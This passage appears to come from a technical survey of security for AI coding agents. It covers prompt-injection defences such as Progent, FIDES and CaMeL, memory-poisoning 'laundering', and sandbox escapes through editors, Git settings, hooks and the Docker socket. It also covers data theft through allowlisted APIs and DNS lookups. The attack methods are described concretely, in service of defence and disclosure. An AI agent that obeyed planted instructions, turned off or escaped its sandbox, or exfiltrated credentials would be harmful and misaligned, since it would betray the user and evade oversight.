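The right permissions may change as the agent learns more, so after a tool call the model can propose new rules. It first decides whether an update might be needed, without seeing the tool's result, which may contain planted text. If so, it reads the result and writes the new rules. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the new rules with the old ones.

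Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

For example, once the tests show that the bug is in one file, the new rules might allow changes only to that file. The solver confirms that they allow nothing new, and the agent loses permission to change the rest of the folder. If the stranger's report instead leads the model to add the key file, the solver detects that the rules would allow more than before. Any such expansion takes effect only if someone approves it.

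The approver can be a person or a setting that automatically approves or denies every expansion of permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool result could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions. The solver reveals any such attempt, but a careless approver can still allow it. The paper also notes that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

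Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. If the agent is allowed to edit a source file, instructions in the stranger's report can lead it to remove a security check from that file. Progent doesn't record whether an argument came from the maintainer or the stranger, so it can't distinguish the harmful edit from a legitimate one.

The three systems also differ in how much a developer has to change:

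| System | What it checks | When the agent chooses its actions | What the developer must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Labels on the context and on each argument | After each result, with some results hidden | Use its planner and label the data sources |
| CaMeL | The sources and permitted readers of each value | Before reading untrusted data | Rebuild the agent around its interpreter |
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | After each result | Add a check between the agent and its tools |

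Progent can run as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't check built-in tools that don't pass through it.

### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the model that writes the rules. They set Progent to approve every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. The agent still completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

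Most of the improvement came from the initial rules, which were written from the user's request alone. When the researchers turned off all updates, only 2.5% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so users would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every action. But the reviewers in this test were looking for inappropriate rules, and an ordinary user might be less careful.

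Some of the remaining failures on ASB came from attack tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

The independent test by Narisetty and colleagues used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They ran everything three times on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo areas. The adaptive attack tried to get Progent's model to add a rule allowing the malicious action by presenting it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

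| Area | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attacks failed on the workspace tasks even without Progent, so those tasks can't show whether it works. In the other two areas, Progent reduced the attacks' average success rate from about 39% to 6%, and the rate was about 4% under the adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues think the adaptive attack's gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the lower rate doesn't mean that Progent handles adaptive attackers especially well.

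Progent had larger drawbacks than in the original study. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. A small model may write poor rules, so we can't tell from these figures how large the drawbacks would be with a stronger one.

Nobody has tested FIDES, CaMeL and Progent with the sustained, adaptive attacks that broke twelve filters and other defences. Software that checks labels or rules should be harder to fool than a classifier, but an attacker could still search for a harmful sequence of permitted actions. The one handwritten attack in this test didn't involve such a search.

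Such systems can also add protection to a model that already resists injections well. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### When the label is wrong from the start

All three systems treat the user's own request as trusted. This failed in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where an employee pasted in a prompt that made the agent steal cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same, and a classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the user appeared to want the action.

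The same prompt would cause trouble for each of the systems above:

- FIDES would label the prompt trusted, so the integrity check would pass. The confidentiality check could still stop the theft if the credentials had a private label. A developer who used only the integrity check would be assuming that any release of private data on a trusted instruction is intentional.
- CaMeL's privileged model would read the prompt as the user's request and could include the theft in its plan. Only the limits on who may read the credentials would be left to stop it.
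- Progent's model could write rules that allow the agent to read and send the file. However, a company can add fixed rules that take priority over those for each task, and one of them could forbid access to credentials.

A confidentiality label on the credentials works even if the attacker's text arrives through a trusted person, because it depends on what the file contains, not on who asked for it. But the developer has to apply the label, and in Microsoft's version of FIDES, a tool with no label counts as trusted and public. If the developer forgets to label a tool that reads customer records, a stranger's text in those records can trigger consequential actions, and the agent can post the records in public. Microsoft is considering making unlabelled tools untrusted by default, which would make this mistake less dangerous but interrupt more legitimate work.

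A single label can also be wrong for part of the data it covers. A bug report contains a number that the repository assigned and a description that a stranger wrote. If the tool labels the whole report untrusted, the agent loses the use of a reliable number. FIDES can label each field separately, but a field may itself mix sources, as when a trusted contributor pastes in a customer's email.

### Leaks through the agent's choices

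Labels follow data, but an agent can also reveal a secret by what it chooses to do. Suppose the agent reads a private file to check whether the library has an unpatched flaw, and starts a public test run only if there is one. The command that starts the test contains no private text, yet anyone who sees the test run learns that the flaw exists.

A single yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters contains 240 bits, so an attacker would need at least 240 such choices to recover it. That is slow and might attract attention, but a single choice can reveal a one-bit secret, such as whether a company plans to accept an offer.

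Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent these leaks. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers the data each action sends but not what an observer can infer from which actions the agent takes. A stronger guarantee would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret, which they consider too restrictive. FIDES also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

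CaMeL has similar weaknesses. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers demonstrated two such leaks. In one, the attacker tries to trigger an error, and whether the error occurs reveals something about the private data.

### When the restrictions get in the way

In some tasks, an agent's next action has to depend on untrusted text. For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email and add any invitation in it to the calendar. The date and place have to come from the email, so a rule that never lets untrusted data influence an action would make the task impossible. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the event, but many such requests would bring back the problem of users approving actions without paying attention. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence.

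Developers could make labels less restrictive by identifying which messages influenced the model. Costa and colleagues describe one method that regenerates the answer from only those messages and gives it their combined label. If the stranger's report had no effect on an answer, the answer could stay trusted.

Microsoft is also considering letting labels expire when the agent shortens a long context. This would restore some of the agent's permissions, but a shortened context can still contain the planted instruction in different words, as can any summary an agent saves for later.

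### Memory that loses its label

Many agents keep notes between sessions. Anthropic says a growing share of what its agents read comes from earlier sessions, including saved memories, instruction files and the working files of scheduled agents. Any of these could hold a planted instruction.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page that contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. An agent reads the page while doing research and saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list.

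Louck calls this "laundering" and identifies three ways it can happen. The agent can summarise the attacker's text, so it appears to come from the agent. A trusted tool can return the text, so it appears to come from the tool. Or the attacker can plant the same claim in several places, so the copies seem to confirm one another.

Louck's solution records where each memory came from when the agent saves it. The record depends on the channel the text arrived through, not on its content, and anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted. If an untrusted memory supplies an important detail of an action, such as the account for a payment, the agent can proceed only if two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that exact action.

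In tests on eight models, the attacks succeeded at these average rates:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging whether the content looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking which memories came from which others | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking labels within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% |

The row for tracking labels within one session represents systems like CaMeL and FIDES, but Louck tested a stand-in written by Louck, not the original software. The stand-in treats anything already in memory as safe, so it was bound to fail when the attacker had put something there. The result shows that labels need to persist between sessions, and a developer could try to add that feature to either system.

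The zero success rates for attacks on Louck's design also largely follow from its rules, which refuse exactly the kind of action that the attacks try to cause. None of the 192 attempts at each type of attack succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The design also blocked all 1,152 attempts when Louck reproduced four attacks published by other researchers. These results assume that the system labels each source correctly. The design also doesn't stop a false memory from misleading the user in an ordinary answer.

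Filtering the content was much less effective. When Louck used a model to score memories for malice, stopping every laundered attack required a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At settings that allowed every legitimate action, at least 25.9% of the laundered attacks succeeded.

A user may also discover that a source was malicious only after the agent has saved several summaries of it. In *ClawMMU* (2026), Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues propose a way to withdraw trust from all of them. Each source has a counter that starts at 0, and each summary stores the counters of the sources behind it. If the user reports an invoice as forged, the system raises its counter to 1. When the agent next loads a summary that recorded the invoice at 0, the system detects the mismatch and stops relying on the summary's old label. The check also covers copies that the system couldn't have found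 and deleted. The researchers have not yet built the system, so nobody knows how well it would work or how often it would interrupt the user.

Jiang and colleagues' system, PerMIT, instead hides untrusted memories from the main model until the user or a separate checking model approves them. The approver sees the exact text, where it came from and the original request. With checking models as approvers, no attacks succeeded on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted memory stays dormant until a later session. But the approver can be wrong, and PerMIT treats every approved memory as trusted.

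The two systems also differ in whether the agent can reuse an approval. In PerMIT, the agent can use an approved value with the same tool again without asking. If the maintainer approves an email address for sending one bug report, the agent can later send a different message there. Louck's approvals work only once and only for the exact action, so the agent would have to ask again before sending the second message.

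## How do ordinary tools carry an agent's actions out of the sandbox?

A planted instruction can take effect outside the sandbox through the files an agent writes, just as it can reach a later session through the agent's saved notes. The agent shares its workspace with ordinary programs on the host, such as code editors and Git tools, and some of these run files they find there. If a stranger's bug report leads a maintainer's agent to write a harmful program in the project folder, the sandbox allows it because the agent needs to write in that folder to do its job. The harm starts when the maintainer's editor runs the program with full access to the machine.

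*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways out of the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The three work for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents on developers' computers. In almost every case, software outside the sandbox acted on something the agent had written, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself. Cymulate, another security company, had described a similar method earlier in 2026, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*. Pillar showed that competing products had the same flaw.

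### A version check that runs the agent's code

Many Python projects contain a virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of the interpreter that runs Python code. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, comes with an extension that looks for these folders when the user opens a project. It runs each interpreter it finds to get its version.

*The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that Cursor's agent could replace the Python interpreter with another program, because the interpreter was in the workspace. The editor's Python extension runs outside the sandbox, so when it checked the interpreter, it ran the replacement with all of the user's privileges. Cursor didn't ask for permission, since the agent had only written a file and the extension's check was routine.

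The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files inside it, so a rule against writing to folders with the usual names wouldn't have helped. Lisichkin got the same result with folders called "data_cache" and "build_output". He recommends turning off the automatic search, or stopping the agent from creating or changing the files that make up an environment. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2, according to *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

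Biba's strict integrity policy would have prevented this attack, but it would also have stopped the maintainer's editor from displaying the agent's work. A more practical rule would let host programs display and store the agent's files, but require a check before running any of them.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. They suggest that companies ask a vendor which files its agent can write, which programs on the host act on those files, and whether anything logs those actions.

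### Lists that leave something out

The Seatbelt framework on a Mac enforces a profile, which is a list of rules for one program. A profile can deny everything by default and then allow what the program needs, as Janus did in 1996, or allow everything by default and then forbid particular actions. In *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, Lisichkin (2026) found that Antigravity's profile allowed everything by default, and that a gap in its list of forbidden actions let the agent start a program outside the sandbox.

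A list like this must cover every dangerous feature of the operating system, including ones Apple adds later. Denying by default is more work, and Lisichkin warns that a developer may spend a week finding out why a program hangs. But people notice a missing rule when it breaks a feature, while a gap in a profile like Antigravity's may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

A sandbox that denies by default can still contain a list of forbidden files. Cursor's agent could write almost anywhere in the workspace, but its sandbox protected Git's settings file because those settings can name helper programs for Git to run. Cohen (2026) found in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that the rule protected the file only at its usual path. Git can keep a project's data, including the settings file, in a folder with another name, where the rule didn't apply. Cursor's Git extension runs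 outside the sandbox and automatically checks new repositories, and during that check Git ran a helper that the agent had chosen.

Cursor's developers had assumed that the path identified the file. They patched the flaw in version 3.0.0. Cohen recommends that a sandbox find where Git actually keeps its settings and protect that location. He also recommends that the extension switch off Git's helpers until the user has confirmed a new repository. The second measure is more robust because it would still work if the sandbox overlooked a file.

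Cursor had already fixed a related flaw. According to PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks*, the agent could once write a hook that ran outside the sandbox the next time the developer made a commit. Version 2.5 restricted writes to Git's configuration paths in February 2026.

An agent that writes software has to create files with all sorts of names, so it is hard to avoid allowing writes throughout the workspace and listing exceptions, as Claude Code does. Such a list is useful as an extra layer, but it will probably miss something, so programs on the host also need safeguards on what they run.

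### Settings that contain commands

For compatibility, Cursor accepts hooks written in Claude Code's format. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) found that Cursor loaded these hooks from a file the agent could write. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the hooks outside the sandbox without asking the user.

Cursor treated the file as ordinary project data because it belonged to another product's format, although it was a list of commands. Cursor also fixed this in version 3.0.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10 and notes that a malicious project could also already contain such a file.

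Cohen recommends requiring separate approval for each workspace hook, with a prompt that shows the command and its source file. His stronger proposal, which doesn't depend on the user's attention, is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands.

Project files have long specified which commands editors and build tools run. Cohen and colleagues point out that people used to write these files and review changes to them. Once an agent can write them, any setting that names a command needs the same restrictions as the command itself.

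### Commands trusted by name

Codex runs most commands in its sandbox, but it used to run a short list of commands that OpenAI considered safe outside the sandbox, without approval. One of them was a Git command that normally just displays a past change but can also write to a file when given certain options. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) showed that a planted instruction could make the agent use this command to alter Git's settings. Git would then run the attacker's program the next time the developer reviewed their changes.

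In Fogel's demonstration, the planted text was in outside documentation that the user had asked Codex to consult. Codex asked for approval when the agent tried to use a download tool, but it ran the Git command without asking.

Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and OpenAI released a fix in version 0.95.0 on 4 February. According to Mend.io's vulnerability database entry *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now inspects the options and any settings supplied with a Git command, and requires approval unless the command is read-only.

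Reviewers at Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, at first couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse the same prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would have stopped the command. Repeated injection tests support his argument.

The general rule is to judge the whole command, including its options, the folder it runs in and the settings it will load. This is hard for a program like Git. Fogel suggests blocking its dangerous options but warns that someone would have to examine every option. Another protection is to keep even "safe" commands in the sandbox. Codex's sandbox now makes the Git folder read-only, which would have blocked this write.

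Checking the whole command still isn't enough if an earlier command has changed how it works. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in how Cursor handled commands built into the shell. The agent could run some of these without approval, even if the user had approved no commands in advance, and use them to change environment variables that affect other programs. The user might then approve a normally harmless Git command that now ran an attacker's code. Docker, the company behind the container software, points out that the approval prompt was accurate but the user never saw the earlier change. Cursor patched this in version 2.3. A tool can avoid the problem by starting each approved command with environment variables that the agent can't alter.

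Other researchers have found similar mistakes in many products. *BadVibes* (2026), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, lists four command-injection findings in Claude Code, three in Cursor, two in Gemini CLI and one in Codex. These counts aren't a reliable way to rank the products, because they depend on how closely the researchers examined each one. In one Gemini CLI case, the checker searched a line of PowerShell for commands, but PowerShell is a full programming language, and the checker missed code that wasn't written as a command.

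### Services outside the sandbox

Some services on the host can do things that a sandboxed command can't. One is the Docker daemon, which many developers have installed as part of Docker Desktop. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, found that agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could reach the daemon when their sandboxes had network access. The agents could use it to start a privileged container, then read and change the user's home directory through that container.

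All three sandboxes denied actions by default, but their rules applied only to the agent's own processes. Docker's service ran outside the sandboxes and made changes on the agent's behalf.

Lisichkin reported nearly the same attack to all three developers and got three different answers:

- Cursor fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) gives version 3.0.0 as the fix and a severity of 7.7.
- OpenAI agreed that Codex wasn't supposed to behave this way and paid for the report, but classified it as informational. It said that Codex's current permissions block such connections unless the user explicitly allows them.
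- Google's Gemini CLI team didn't consider it a bug, because the documentation already described the risk.

Only Cursor has resolved the Docker issue, although Techzine reports without qualification that it "has also since been resolved". OpenAI's answer is reasonable for people who keep the default settings, but it gives less protection to someone who allows the connection so that an agent can run tests in a container. That person may not realise that this also gives the agent access to their home directory.

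Whoever sets up a sandbox should assume the agent can do anything a reachable service can do, so the sandbox should block local services by default. If the maintainer's agent needs Docker, the maintainer can run the agent and Docker in a separate virtual machine that contains only the project, so Docker has no private files to expose.

### Settings that take effect too early

Coding agents often ask whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files take effect before Claude Code had asked. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings define a hook. Claude Code read those settings at startup, so the hook ran before the question appeared.

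Exploiting the three flaws didn't require a model to follow a planted instruction, so better training couldn't have prevented it. Claude Code's developers had assumed that reading a local settings file was safe. They fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts a folder before it reads or runs the folder's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from local programs the way they would a request from the internet.

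Cursor's command-line tool had a similar flaw. A project's settings could name an MCP server, and the tool ran the command to start that server as soon as the user opened the project. The user got no warning, according to *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Cursor fixed the flaw in a September 2025 version.

Asking the user to approve a settings file doesn't help if the file can change afterward. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI command injection vulnerability* describes a version of Codex that trusted a settings file based on its location, regardless of its contents. An attacker could get a harmless entry accepted into a shared project and later replace it with a malicious command, and Codex wouldn't ask for approval again. A tool can prevent this by storing a checksum of the approved settings and asking for new approval if they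 change.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox was supposed to keep the commands inside it from changing the project's settings, but it didn't protect one settings file if that file didn't exist when Claude Code started. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725*, malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks to it. Those hooks would run with the host's privileges the next time the user started Claude Code.

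Version 2.1.2 fixed this. The developers had protected existing files but overlooked one that the agent could create. A sandbox should protect the location of a potentially dangerous file even if the file doesn't exist yet. Developers should also test the sandbox on an empty project, because testing on one that already had the settings file wouldn't have revealed the gap.

### Limits the model can change

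A coding agent often chooses the folder in which a command runs. Until version 0.39.0, released in September 2025, Codex could also treat that folder as the command's writable area. CIRCL's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025) says the folder could be outside the one where the user had started the session. A model under a stranger's influence could therefore give itself permission to change files outside the workspace. The flaw didn't affect the sandbox's block on network access.

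Before the fix, Codex let the model's choice of working folder determine where the model could write. According to GitLab's advisory database, the repaired version sets that boundary based on where the user started the session. The model can still ask to work in another folder, but its request no longer changes where it may write.

Cursor later fixed a similar mistake in version 3.0. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026), Cato AI Labs discovered two flaws, together called DuneSlide, each with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47155* (2026) reports that they involved the working folder and symbolic links, which are files that point to another location.

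OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent, gave the model even more direct control by letting it turn off the sandbox. Its tool for running commands had a switch for this, which the model could set in any call and which worked under the default settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 and notes that the project's threat model classified the language model as untrusted. The developers patched the flaw in version 0.5.1.

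Unlike Claude Code in manual mode, OpenClaude didn't require anyone to approve the exception, even in advance. A model may request an exception, but only the user, the operator or a policy they control should be able to grant it. The MITRE report required the same of a reference monitor.

### Built-in tools that skip the sandbox

Like Claude Code, Antigravity had a built-in tool that its sandbox didn't cover. Antigravity's Secure Mode is supposed to run every command in a sandbox, restrict network access and prevent writes outside the workspace. Lisichkin (2026) found that the built-in tool for finding files by name bypassed Secure Mode (*Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*).

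The tool passed the agent's search pattern to an ordinary search program without checking it properly. The program could therefore treat part of the pattern as an option, and one option made it run code. The developers had assumed that a search couldn't do anything else.

Unlike prompt injection, this problem has a complete fix, similar to the one for SQL injection. The tool can mark which part of the search program's input is the pattern, so that the program never treats any of it as an option. Running the search program in the sandbox would also limit the damage from similar mistakes. Developers should apply the same rule to every built-in tool that starts another program, even if the tool seems harmless.

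### Links that lead out of the workspace

A project folder might contain a symbolic link called "notes" that points to the maintainer's home directory. A path that goes through "notes" appears to stay inside the workspace but leads to the home directory. If the sandbox checks the path as written and follows the link afterwards, it can open files in the home directory that it was supposed to block.

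Anthropic encountered this problem while designing Cowork's access to folders. Its rule is to follow all links before checking the path. The program should then open the exact location it checked, because an agent that can change a link after the check but before the write could redirect the file.

Programs that copy files out of a sandbox can write to the wrong place. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in Docker's copy command that let a malicious container create or overwrite files outside the folder the user chose, during a routine copy. Docker later confirmed that the tool for copying files out of Docker Sandboxes, its product for isolating agents, had the same flaw. A copying program should treat everything from the sandbox as untrusted, including file names and links, and confirm that each file ends up in the chosen folder.

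### The dispute over Antigravity

Google accepted both Antigravity findings in Pillar's series as valid but downgraded them because it considered them difficult to exploit. It said an attack would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a repository containing a planted instruction.

One finding was the gap in Antigravity's list of forbidden actions. Lisichkin (2026), *A time bomb in .vscode*, describes the other, which uses a feature that Antigravity inherits from the editor Visual Studio Code. A project can contain tasks that run automatically when the user opens it. Antigravity stopped the agent from changing several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but not the one that defines these tasks. The agent could therefore plant a task that would run outside the sandbox the next time the user opened the project.

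Pillar answers that developers trust unfamiliar repositories every day, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. An attacker may not even need an unfamiliar repository, since the maintainer in the bug-report example works only in their own and the stranger's text still reaches the agent.

Google's assessment is more convincing for the gap in the list, because that attack works only if the user has turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and set Antigravity to run commands without asking. Lisichkin replies that people choose that setting when they get tired of approving commands, and that someone who has turned on the sandbox expects it to protect them. The task attack works even in Secure Mode, though only after the user reopens the project, which most developers will eventually do.

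Pillar's demonstrations don't show how often such attacks would succeed in practice. Several gave the agent a direct instruction, which Lisichkin says is easiest to reproduce. He argues that the same instructions would work from a README file or a code comment, but the posts don't measure how often a model would follow them. Bugcrowd had difficulty reproducing the Codex attack, which suggests that the success rate may be low for some models.

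There is also no public evidence that attackers were using Cursor's hook flaw when it was disclosed. GCVE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no known exploitation on 16 June, the day after publication. A standard forecasting model estimated the chance of exploitation at about 0.14%. But an attack on one developer's laptop is harder for outsiders to observe than an attack on a public server, so this is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

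Pillar also has a commercial interest in the dispute. Its product records which files an agent wrote and which programs outside the sandbox then used them, so it benefits if companies conclude that the vendors' sandboxes aren't enough. The vendors' responses support Pillar's reports of individual flaws. Cursor published advisories, OpenAI paid for the reports and Google accepted the findings as valid, but this doesn't show that companies need a separate monitoring product.

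The seven findings had these outcomes:

| Finding | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced Python interpreter | Cursor | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Git settings in a renamed folder | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Hook in Claude Code's format | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Git command trusted by name | Codex | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Access to Docker's service | Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0; Codex relies on its default permissions; Gemini CLI treats it as a documented risk |
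| Gap in the list of forbidden actions | Antigravity | Downgraded, with no fix announced |
| Task that runs when a project opens | Antigravity | Downgraded, with no fix announced |

The Next Web, citing Neowin, reported in July that Google had not patched either Antigravity flaw, and Lisichkin's posts don't mention a fix. Leaving Secure Mode on avoids the conditions required for the attack on the list, but preventing the task attack requires a change to the editor. Adding the overlooked file to Antigravity's list would stop this version of the task attack. Lisichkin thinks another file would eventually cause the same problem, and that the lasting fix is for the editor to stop automatically running settings an agent has written.

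To do that, the editor has to know which files came from the agent. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, which would extend integrity labels from the agent's context to the files it creates. macOS already does something similar. It marks files that a sandboxed program creates, and its launch service refuses to run marked programs. The attack on Antigravity's list worked by producing a program without the mark. A host that relies on such labels therefore has to treat unlabelled files as untrusted, even though this would sometimes block a program the user wrote.

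## How does data leave through connections that are allowed?

If an agent's sandbox already permits a connection that can carry stolen keys, a planted instruction can make the agent send them out without help from a program on the host. Sending data out is the last of the three conditions for data theft, and most sandboxes leave some way to do it so that the agent can work. Writing for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a network bypass can amount to a sandbox escape even when the virtual machine works as designed.

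### What an egress proxy can read

An egress proxy is a program that every connection from the sandbox has to pass through. Suppose the maintainer's agent uploads a file to a web service. The upload reveals information in stages:

1. The agent's command looks up the service's hostname to find its numeric address.
2. The command connects to that address and states the hostname, usually unencrypted, so that the server can present the right certificate.
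3. The command and the server set up encryption.
4. The command sends the request. It contains the hostname again, the path of the function it wants to use, usually a key that identifies an account, and the file.

According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, Vercel's filter ordinarily checks the connection's stated hostname against the allowlist, then forwards the encrypted traffic without reading it. Other proxies check only the IP address or decrypt the whole request.

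| Information | Filter on addresses | Filter on hostnames | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hostname stated at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Function, key and file in the request | No | No | Yes |
| Who owns the account | No | No | Only if it recognises the key |

Filtering by IP address is imprecise because many unrelated sites can share an address and a site's address can change. Filtering by hostname is more precise, but the hostname a program gives when setting up an encrypted connection can differ from the one inside the encrypted request. Some hosting companies use the hostname inside the request to choose which customer's site receives it. A program can therefore give an allowed hostname during setup and reach a different site behind the same servers, a technique called domain fronting. Many providers reject requests whose hostnames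 don't match, but Vercel's filter doesn't prevent the mismatch by default. Vercel suggests allowing only hostnames whose servers host nothing else, or decrypting the request and overwriting the hostname inside it.

To decrypt a request, the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the destination's, and the sandbox has to trust the authority that issued it. Vercel creates a separate authority for each sandbox, and so does Cloudflare (2026), another cloud company. Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains with rules that need it. Some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and refuse the connection until someone adds the new authority to that list.

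Even a proxy that decrypts everything can't tell from a key alone whether the account belongs to the user or to a thief.

### The Cowork file upload

Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, so its allowlist included the API's address. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this connection to steal files. The attacker needed to get a malicious file into the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.

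Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through the API with the attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. The virtual machine had kept Claude away from the rest of the computer, and every connection had gone to an approved address.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which decrypts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

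The check has to happen on the user's side because, to Anthropic's servers, an upload from Cowork looks like one from any other program, and the attacker's key is valid. If the check runs in a proxy inside the virtual machine, though, a program that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it. Vercel runs its firewall on the host, where code in the sandbox can't change it.

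Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", having previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain allows every function reachable through it, so allowing the API had meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic also notes that the allowlist proxy it had built itself failed, while established components such as the virtual machine software held up.

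The maintainer's agent needs access to GitHub. A proxy could likewise replace any token the agent sends with the maintainer's own, so nothing would go to a stranger's account. But the agent could still post the keys in a public comment from the maintainer's account. Anthropic's fix works for Cowork because files in the user's own account stay private. On a service that allows public posts, the proxy also has to restrict which functions the agent can use.

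An allowlist can also include destinations the team didn't choose. GitLab, which hosts code and runs agents on it, always lets its agents reach four destinations, including the team's GitLab site. If that site has public projects, an agent with permission to write to them could publish private data there, even if the team had approved no domains.

### Name lookups

When a program looks up a hostname, a server called a resolver forwards the lookup until it reaches the name server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run its name server and record the lookups. A lookup for a name that contains stolen text therefore delivers the text to the domain's owner, even if the sandbox blocks any connection that would follow. A name can have up to 253 characters, so a 40-character key fits in one lookup.

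The allowlist in Docker Sandboxes covered web requests, but the product's name server forwarded every lookup without checking it against the list, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The flaw has a severity of 5.7 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 as affected.

Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, showed that code could use DNS lookups to send data out of the sandbox in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* warns users not to rely on the sandbox's network mode to block all outgoing data, even though the mode sounds closed.

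The fix is to apply the allowlist to DNS lookups as well as connections. Vercel does this when a policy lists domains, and its strictest mode blocks lookups entirely. But a policy that lists only IP addresses leaves every lookup open, even if all those addresses are on a private network. A developer who allows one internal database by its IP address might think the sandbox is cut off from the internet, when code inside it could still send data out through lookups.

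Other protocols need the same treatment. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, when it first created a sandbox's network. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) says that Docker didn't restore the block when it rebuilt the network after a restart, so the sandbox could then send ICMP messages to any host. Testing a new sandbox wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Servers that pass data on

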